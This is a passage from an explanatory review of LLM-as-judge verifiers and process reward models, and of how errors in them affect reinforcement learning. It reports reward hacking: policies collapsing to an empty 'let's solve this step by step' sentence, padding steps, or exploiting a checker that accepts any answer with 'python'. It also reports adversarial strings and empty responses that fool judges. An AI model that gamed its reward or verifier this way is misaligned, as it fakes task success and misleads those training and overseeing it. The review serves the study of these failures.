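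The training data also included correct solutions for the model to imitate, in the hope that learning to solve problems and learning to judge solutions would help each other. The total loss is L_verify + λ·L_solve, where λ sets the weight of solving relative to judging. To score a solution, the verifier writes several rationales, normally 32, and averages the probability of "Yes" across them, so a mistake in one rationale has less effect.

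In one GSM8K problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 and two other services that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair. He saves $34. One solution used $10 as the full price of the pair instead of the price of each service, which gave a discounted price of $8 and a wrong answer of $42. A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the pair costs $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

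### Gains in 2024 and use in 2026

Using a Gemma2-9B verifier to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions (best-of-N) raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. A verifier trained only on these grade-school problems also raised accuracy on the much harder MATH problems from 28% to 44.6%. Its verdicts on MATH could be less decisive. On one problem, it detected an algebra error that a discriminative verifier missed, but it gave the solution an average score of 0.438, only just low enough to reject it.

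These gains came on older tests such as GSM8K, where a verifier now has little left to add. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that reasoning models have since reached near-perfect scores on competitions such as AIME, which are far harder than GSM8K.

Many training pipelines now use generative verifiers that receive a reference answer and only have to decide whether a response matches it. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used such verifiers to provide rewards in various domains, and trained them without written rationales. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used a language-model verifier for both training and evaluation, and found that a strong verifier mattered most when answers were hard to check.

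Generative verifiers do well on ordinary test sets. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on VerifyBench, a set of human-labelled verdicts. A rule-based checker was right 67.0% of the time, GPT-4o 94.2% and OpenAI's o1 95.7%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* combined rules with a language model that checked only the answers the rules had rejected. The combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

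Checking can also take fewer tokens than solving. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested GPT-4o as both solver and checker on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. When it solved the problems itself, it was right 95.2% of the time and wrote an average of 482 tokens per problem. When it checked answers from the much smaller Qwen3-4B, 95.4% of the answers it accepted were right, and it wrote only 193 tokens.

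The best argument for generative verifiers is that they can check work that has no answer key. People can find a hole in a proof without knowing the right proof, and a model that looks for holes many times is more likely to find one. A written criticism is also a specific claim that a person or another model can check. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses both ideas.

### A trained grader for written proofs

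Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof and had a language model write candidate proofs. Mathematical experts gave each proof in a sample a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to write an analysis of each proof and end with a score. If the output followed the required format, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ was the verifier's.

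If an expert scored a proof 0.5, this reward gives the verifier full credit for predicting 0.5, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. So experts also scored the verifier's analyses, and those scores were used to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the alleged flaws are real and justify the predicted score. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. These ratings are weaker evidence of quality than expert ratings would be.

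The verifier's score then became the main reward for training a prover. When models wrote a proof and graded it in one go, they tended to declare it correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. The prover therefore had to append an analysis of its own proof, and its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its analysis)

When the verifier scores a proof 0, a prover that also scores it 0 and accurately describes its flaws can still earn a reward of 0.24, while a prover that gives it a perfect score earns nothing.

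As the prover improves, its mistakes become subtler and the verifier needs new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier produces several reviews, and the criticism counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If no analysis contains a valid criticism, the label is 1. The remaining proofs are discarded or sent to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks, but give no figures.

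For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. It fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 4 of the 6 from China's 2024 olympiad, with partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest where the best human score that year was 90.

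Unnamed mathematical experts graded these contest proofs. DeepSeek's own experts also graded its answers on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind, while the scores of rival systems came from an earlier publication. Other results had no human grader. On 91 in-house problems, the final verifier scored DeepSeekMath-V2 above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because it, unlike its rivals, was trained to score well with earlier versions of that verifier.

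The contest results show that a learned verifier can train a very strong prover, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the verifier accepts wrong proofs. All 20 fully solved contest problems had proofs that passed every check, which is evidence of few false negatives under heavy search. Only four problems remained unsolved, and even if the verifier rejected the final proof for each, a verifier that accepts half of all wrong proofs would also reject all four about one time in 16. Seed-Prover also solved 5 of the 6 IMO problems in 2025, and it writes its proofs in Lean, so a proof kernel can check them.

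### Accepting answers with no content

A verifier that is accurate on ordinary answers can still misjudge unusual ones. Zhao and colleagues noticed this when a model in training began to produce short, empty responses because its judge was accepting them. They then tested a range of judges on ten responses that contained no answer and no reasoning, so every acceptance was a false positive. The judges saw a question, its reference answer and one of these responses, with the questions taken from five benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

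| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average false positive rate on empty responses | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, yet one accepts empty responses more than four times as often as the other. Larger models didn't reliably have lower false positive rates either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with fairly low false positive rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B from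 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Removing the question from the prompt helped more. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B went from accepting 87.6% of the empty responses to accepting none, possibly because a judge that sees the question solves it and then compares the reference with its own answer instead of with the response. Many answers outside mathematics can't be judged without the question, however. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the acceptance rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%.

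*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested other verifiers with artificial patterns such as garbled text. Every generative verifier in the study was easy to fool, including those trained for verification. Gupta and Joshi give the highest attack success rate as 77.9%. The discriminative verifiers were much more robust, but the paper uses "discriminative" for models that state a verdict without reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues would count a model that immediately answers "Yes" or "No" as generative, so the comparison is mainly between verifiers that write reasoning and verifiers that don't.

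The same study shows that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. General-verifier, a small model that reasons before it decides, was the best of the verifiers tested on answers that a rule-based checker had failed to accept. About 90% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it recognised 86% of the correct ones. But when Zhao and colleagues tested it, it accepted one of their empty responses on 87.0% of AIME problems.

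Retraining can fix this specific weakness. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually says nothing of substance, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B to give its verdict directly. The resulting judge accepted empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, and accepted no single response more than 2.9% of the time on any benchmark. Its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data. However, most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the ordinary examples, since a model trained on those alone accepted empty responses 1.1% of the time on average.

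These figures cover one family of inputs, and an attacker can look for others. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers used a judge's output probabilities to find words that would trigger acceptance. They pushed the false positive rate above 90% on 22 of 24 judge-dataset pairs. These rates are an upper bound, because the method produces text that a normal model would rarely write. With more realistic additions, the rates were between 27.5% and 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

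### Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch

Verifiers also accept many wrong answers that nobody designed to fool them. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models (GPT-4o and others with 2 to 72 billion parameters) solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15 without a reference answer.

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the rise is not simply due to the stronger model's errors being on harder problems. At a false positive rate of 32%, an acceptance can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most about 3. At 83%, the limit is about 1.2, so an acceptance is almost no evidence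 that the answer is correct.

Weak models often make obvious mistakes. For example, when asked for the probability that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. A verifier can catch this contradiction without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case at the start and reason consistently from there, so the verifier has to notice the missing case.

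Zhou and colleagues checked this explanation on 98,782 wrong answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini flag self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers, and found that these were rarer in answers from stronger models. The labels come from a language model and may contain errors, but the trend agrees with the examples the researchers examined.

### Correct answers to hard problems

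Verifiers reject correct answers more often when problems are hard. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifiers in Zhou's data rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% in the easiest quarter. The rate at which ordinary verifiers rejected wrong answers had no clear relationship with difficulty.

Verifiers often reject correct answers because they solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random one back, and the solver must find the probability that the bags match again. GPT-4o was given the correct answer, 1/3, to check. Its evaluation correctly stated that two of the six balls Bob could choose would make the bags match, but it still gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections that Zhou and colleagues analysed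 contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

A verifier that judges answers by comparing them with its own can do worse than chance when there are few possible answers. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always settles on a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, because those match its own. Zhou and colleagues saw such below-chance performance on hard logical reasoning problems.

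At a solve rate of 1%, 15.4% of the answers that the previous section's example verifier accepts are correct. If it accepted 51% of correct answers instead of 90%, that share would drop to 9.3%.

### Larger judges and longer reasoning

A better problem-solver is usually a better verifier, but the advantage shrinks on hard problems, where people need it most. Zhou and colleagues found that verification accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own solve rate on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off on hard ones. Among mathematics problems that models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 0.7 as verifiers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which a verifier accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, and guessing gives 0.5.

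Repeating the mathematics tests with Qwen3-235B produced the same patterns. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering rejected more wrong answers as problems got easier, which was an improvement, but they still caught fewer errors from stronger models. When strong models wrote the answers, neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points.

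These judges all date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones are surely better at judging a fixed set of answers, but the models they judge have improved too. Adding more judges doesn't help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes.

DeepSeek's retraining addresses the problem more directly, since the verifier keeps learning from the prover's latest proofs. But the training labels come from the same family of models. If every analysis misses a flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next round of training teaches the verifier that the flawed proof is correct.

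## Process reward models outside their training data

A process reward model (PRM) is a learned verifier that scores each step of a solution, while the judges in the previous section score whole answers. Step scores let a search abandon a bad line of reasoning early. In training, they can give the good and bad parts of a long solution different credit, whereas a check of the final answer gives every step the same credit. These benefits depend on what the scores measure and whether they stay accurate on solutions unlike those in the PRM's training data.

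### Where step labels come from

People can label steps by hand, as they did for PRM800K, a public dataset of solutions to mathematics problems. But this is expensive, and *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes how a PRM called Math-Shepherd avoided the cost by sampling. A language model continues the solution from a given step several times, and a program checks the final answers:

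label of a step = continuations that reach the right answer / continuations sampled

This label estimates the chance of success from that step on, so it can be high for an invalid step and low for a valid one. Suppose a problem asks how much change a customer gets from a $20 note after buying four notebooks at $3 each, and a solution wrongly begins "The notebooks cost $14". If six of eight continuations correct the error and reach $8, the step gets a label of 0.75. A valid first step in a hard geometry problem gets a label of 0.125 if only one of eight continuations succeeds.

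A PRM that predicts these labels perfectly will score the wrong step far above the valid one. Within one problem, the labels can still rank alternatives, since "The notebooks cost $12" would probably get a label close to 1. But no threshold separates valid steps from invalid ones across problems. The same wrong step also gets a higher label when a stronger model writes the continuations, because that model repairs more mistakes.

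Other PRMs are designed to judge validity directly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied one PRM of each type. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM predicts the chance of success, so they used its score after the last step to score the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score.

Most validity labels are positive even if most solutions fail, because a solution usually contains several correct steps before its first mistake. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are. They argue that training on such unbalanced data makes PRMs accept too many incorrect steps. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, the Qwen PRM accepted 95.4% of the correct steps and 69.3% of the incorrect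 ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a step is correct by less than 1.4. Together with the PRM's precision of 89.4%, these rates imply that about 86% of the steps in the test are correct, so a scorer that accepted every step would already have a precision of about 86%.

PRMs have improved on standard tests. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution, *GPRM* (2026) reports an average score of 31.5 for Math-Shepherd and 74.3 for its own, newer model. But these tests use a fixed set of solutions, and a PRM in use may have to score text that looks quite different.

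### Step scores and reasoning models

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested the Qwen PRM with seven language models on three sets of mathematics problems. Four of the seven were ordinary mathematical models, which write a solution directly. The other three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1), which generate long reasoning before they answer. At each step, the language model wrote five candidate continuations and the system kept the one with the highest PRM score.

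Choosing steps by score raised the ordinary models' accuracy by up to 75% in relative terms. It didn't help the reasoning models, and lowered their accuracy by up to 14%. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because DeepSeekMath, one of the ordinary models, was also trained with it and still benefited from choosing steps by score.

Dontsov and colleagues suspected that the PRM was reacting to style. They first used simple linear models to predict its final scores from the activity in its earlier layers. This worked fairly well as early as the second layer for text by reasoning models, but only in the later layers for ordinary solutions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features, and found 50 features that were much more active on text by reasoning models. Ten of these responded to mathematical content, and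 the other 40 responded to formatting such as whitespace, punctuation and special characters.

The 80% figure does not show that these features cause bad scores. Dontsov and colleagues selected them because they distinguish the two kinds of text, and formatting is an obvious difference between the two. Testing for causation would require switching the features off and seeing whether the scores improve. Another possible explanation is that the PRM penalises every wrong step. Reasoning models often try an idea, find that it fails and drop it, so such a PRM could steer them away from useful exploration. The loss of accuracy is real under either explanation, although the experiment covers only one PRM.

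### Changing length, order and tone

Text by a new model differs from the training data in many ways at once. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, changed one property at a time. They had Llama-3-70B write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems and insert a mistake into half of them. After removing unusable cases, they had 4,687 solutions, which they altered in three ways:

- adding redundant steps that restate or recheck earlier ones
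- reordering steps that do not depend on each other
- adding confident phrases such as "clearly"

None of these changes should affect whether a solution is correct. The table shows how strongly each PRM's scores correlated with correctness at first, and how much each change reduced that correlation. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Scorer | Original correlation | Drop after adding steps | Drop after reordering | Drop after confident phrases |
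|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B prompted as a judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Length and order mattered, while tone hardly did. Whether length or order mattered more depended on the PRM. RLHFlow's scores carried little information to begin with. The prompted judge was a little less accurate than most of the PRMs on the original solutions but much more stable.

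Part of the effect of length comes from averaging. If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, extra steps raise it whenever they score above that average. For example, adding four easy restatements that average 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the score from 0.6 to 0.75. The Qwen PRM's score rose by more than a tenth for 47.6% of the lengthened solutions.

The result for reordering is less certain. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 altered solutions and found the reasoning still valid in 88.7% of the reordered ones, compared with 96.4% of the lengthened ones. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid cases they found, but others may remain among the unchecked solutions, so some of the drop may be a correct response to broken logic.

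The best of the three simple defences tested took the lower of the PRM's score and a language model's score, but it was only moderately good at telling altered solutions from unaltered ones.

Tiwari and colleagues likewise found that rewording a solution barely moved the scores of the Skywork and Qwen PRMs, with average changes of at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some changes that should have mattered also had little effect: inserting a false assumption lowered Skywork's score by only 0.15 on average, and deleting the question lowered Qwen's by only 0.07. The team also attacked the smallest Skywork PRM by searching for a string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise its scores for flawed solutions. Adding the string to eight flawed solutions not used in the search raised their average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The same method had little effect on the larger Skywork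 PRM and failed against Qwen's.

### Training a policy on step scores

Training can exploit a PRM's weaknesses even if nobody designs an attack. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average reward more likely.

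With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a PRM that looks for wrong steps does not penalise it.

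To find out where the Skywork reward came from, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 AIME, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so 43% of the gain was due to style. Rewording barely affects the scores of ordinary solutions, but it mattered here because training had selected for wording that this PRM scored highly. The other 57% of the gain survived rewording, but it can't reflect much real progress, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. The policy was too weak for AIME problems from the start, so the experiment shows rewards rising without accuracy but gives little evidence of how much the same training would damage a capable model.

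The way step scores are combined affects how a policy exploits them. By 2024, researchers had already seen policies repeat correct but needless steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Xiong and colleagues blame the usual practice of crediting a step with the sum of later rewards, because every extra step with a positive score raises the total. They use the lowest later score instead, so padding no longer helps. But taking the minimum can reward saying very little, because each further step is another chance of a low score. The empty sentence above came from a policy trained on the lowest step score. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained on an approximate minimum wrote one correct step and stopped. In *ScalePRM* (2025), step counts kept rising under some reward formulas, while solutions shrank to a single step under another.

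Rewarding steps can work well if the reward is exact. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role. A program can compute every minimal set of features that settles the decision, so it can exactly score the reasons a model cites. Training on this score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on policies the models had not seen.

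Arunkumar and colleagues then trained on a weaker reward that checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. This reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. It did not penalize citing irrelevant features, and one explanation late in training listed eight features when three were enough. A second reward gave credit for citing the deciding features and ignored any extra ones. The policy exploited it in the same way, and the true score ended at 0.692. A reward for the right decision alone reached its maximum almost at once, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Random errors in the reward weakened learning. The imperfect rewards that did no harm, including one that used a language model to read the explanations, still ranked explanations in roughly the right order. Most of the imperfect rewards were hand-written programs, so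 the experiment can't show how often learned PRMs fail in this way. It does show that the direction of the errors matters, because the policy exploited the rewards that gave too much credit for something it could easily do more of.

### Better scorers and fresh labels

Several methods reduce these failures, but none makes step scores sound, because the scores are still either a network's predictions or estimates of the chance of success.

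Agrawal and colleagues trained the Qwen PRM to rank correct next steps above incorrect ones, using pairs of the two. They created difficult incorrect examples by placing a later step of the same solution too early. On PRMBench, the false positive rate (incorrect steps accepted) fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the false negative rate (correct steps rejected) rose from 4.3% to 12.7%.

Training a small Qwen policy on the improved PRM's scores instead of the original's raised the share of GSM8K problems it solved from 31.2% to 42.5%. The gain on MATH-500 was much smaller, from 14.2% to 15.8%, and results on two harder sets were slightly worse.

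Step scores can still be useful under distribution shift. Although the training pairs were all mathematical, the new PRM was better than the original at choosing among programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems. It was also better at choosing among solutions by a Llama model, whose style differs from that of the Qwen models.

Another approach is to keep updating the scorer as the policy changes. PRIME, a 2025 method described briefly in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), derives step rewards from the policy's own solutions and checks of their final answers. Using fresh solutions keeps the scorer's training data close to the policy's current style, which directly addresses distribution shift. But the labels still concern final answers, so an invalid step can earn credit if the solution happens to end correctly.

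*ProcessThinker* (2026) scores each step during training by sampling new continuations from it, instead of using a learned scorer. On four benchmarks that combine images and text, its model averaged 56.3% at the start, 57.6% after training on final answers alone, and 59.7% after training on the sampled step scores. The policy can't exploit a scoring network's errors, because there is no scoring network. But it can still get a high reward for a wrong step that it usually repairs, as in the notebook example, and the extra sampling takes a lot of computation.

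### Keeping an exact check of the answer

Developers can also train without step scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 this way, and that rewards for correct final answers were enough. This approach has a drawback on hard problems. GRPO compares the rewards of different answers to the same problem, so the reward provides no training signal if every answer fails. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers, all eight fail with probability 0.99^8, or about 92%.

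*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only when all the answers to a problem are wrong. If some are right, the exact check alone determines the reward. When all are wrong, the PRM compares their steps, and the policy learns to favour steps followed by high scores. Because the scores are compared with each other, a trick that raises every score for a problem by the same amount gains nothing. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion. The remaining risk is that the PRM determines the reward on the hardest problems, where its scores are least reliable. The paper reports that PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder sets.

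*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses both signals on every problem. One example asks for the largest value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. A model assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4. The right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81, yet the PRM gave the tidy but wrong solution a score of 0.736.

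To keep such scores from competing with the exact check, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract the average score of all wrong answers to the same problem. In this example the average was 0.643, which left the solution a bonus of 0.093. They scale this bonus and add it to the reward for correctness. With eight sampled answers per problem, this method reached 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on 2023 AMC problems. Training on final answers alone reached 69.7% and 52.0%, even with 16 samples per problem. Wrong solutions with above-average scores still get a bonus, and if every answer to a problem is wrong, the step scores alone determine what the policy learns.

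Both methods check every final answer during training, and checking only some of them may not be enough. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* supplemented the step scores with exact rewards on 10% of the training data. When the scores came from a conventional, supervised PRM, every trained model still ended up exploiting them, and the exact rewards did not necessarily improve final accuracy or delay the exploitation.

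## Training a policy against an imperfect verifier

An exact check of the final answer protects training only to the extent that the check is correct. On many tasks, the available verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones, and these errors affect training differently than they affect best-of-N. During training, the verifier checks many thousands of answers, and its results change the model that generates the next ones. Some errors barely slow training, while others produce a model that solves almost nothing.

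### One training step

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one step of RLVR with GRPO into four parts:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, here 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
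4. It adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. With an exact checker, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Now suppose the verifier also accepts one of the wrong answers. Each of the three accepted answers then has an advantage of about +1.29, and each of the other five about −0.77. The update reinforces the accepted wrong answer as strongly as each correct one. If all eight answers receive the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

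### Why random errors only shrink the signal

An error is random, in this literature, if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct and on nothing else about the answer. As before, let p be the solve rate, t the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and f its false positive rate. A correct answer then earns t on average, a wrong one earns f, and the average over all answers is pt + (1 − p)f. Subtracting this average gives

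- for correct answers: t − pt − (1 − p)f = (1 − p)(t − f)
- for wrong answers: f − pt − (1 − p)f = −p(t − f)

Both lines contain the factor t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index, J. Since t is 1 minus the false negative rate,

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

An exact checker has J = 1. Random errors multiply the average signal by J but don't change its direction if J is positive. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is J/σ.

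Rad and colleagues treat training as a continuous process and derive how fast the solve rate changes:

dp/dt = η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor on the right except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines whether the solve rate rises or falls. If J is positive, the solve rate rises towards 100%. If J is zero, correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward, and there is no systematic progress. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average, and the solve rate falls towards zero.

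With the earlier verifier, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, resampling until an answer is accepted gives at most 15.4% accuracy at a solve rate of 1%. But the verifier's J is 0.85, so training against it should eventually bring the solve rate to 100%. Training does better because it averages over many verdicts instead of relying on one, and correct answers earn more reward on average. According to the formula, the verifier's errors do slow training. Compared with an exact checker, it trains the policy 85% as fast at a solve rate of 50%, but only 36% as fast at 1%. If the policy never solves a problem, the solve rate stays at zero with any verifier.

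Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of a small Qwen model learning to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Even when J was positive, the errors lowered the final scores reached within the training budget. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3 it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so J alone did not determine the score. Many training methods also penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. The theory predicts that, with such a penalty, the solve rate settles at a level that depends on J, and longer training does not close the gap left by the errors.

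### Small losses from flipped rewards

Several experiments support the hopeful view that a policy can learn despite verifier errors. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones earned 0. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. Flipping 40% gives J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, a value of 0.2. At 50%, where J is zero, the model didn't learn.

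In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to flip every test result for the whole group of answers. Without flips, the model's programs passed 89.0% of the tests on validation problems. The average loss was under one percentage point at flip rates up to 20%, 2.0 points at 30%, and substantially larger from 40%. The true losses could be larger, because there were only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

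Flipping a whole group is a mild kind of error. It negates every advantage, so with a flip rate of e, the policy receives the correct learning signal with probability 1 − e and its negative with probability e. The average is (1 − 2e) times the correct signal, or 60% of it at a flip rate of 20%. When Plesner and colleagues flipped results at a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 for whole groups, 0.864 for individual answers and 0.854 for single test results, although all three kinds of noise have J = 0.8. GRPO learns from the ranking within a group, and individual flips scramble that ranking instead of preserving or reversing it. These comparisons rest on as few as two runs each, but a second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar pattern.

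Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runner with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy peaked at 0.704 and later fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each figure comes from a single run, so comparing them can't establish which difference between the judges mattered.

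The flipping experiments use random errors, so they don't capture how a policy can exploit a real verifier's consistent mistakes. A rule-based checker that accepts a particular wrong answer will accept it every time, so a policy can learn to repeat that answer.

### One word that ruins training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a verifier's errors follow a pattern. They used decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the true accuracy. They took an exact checker, added one kind of error at a time and trained two models for 500 steps.

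| Error added to the checker | Final accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Final accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
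| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

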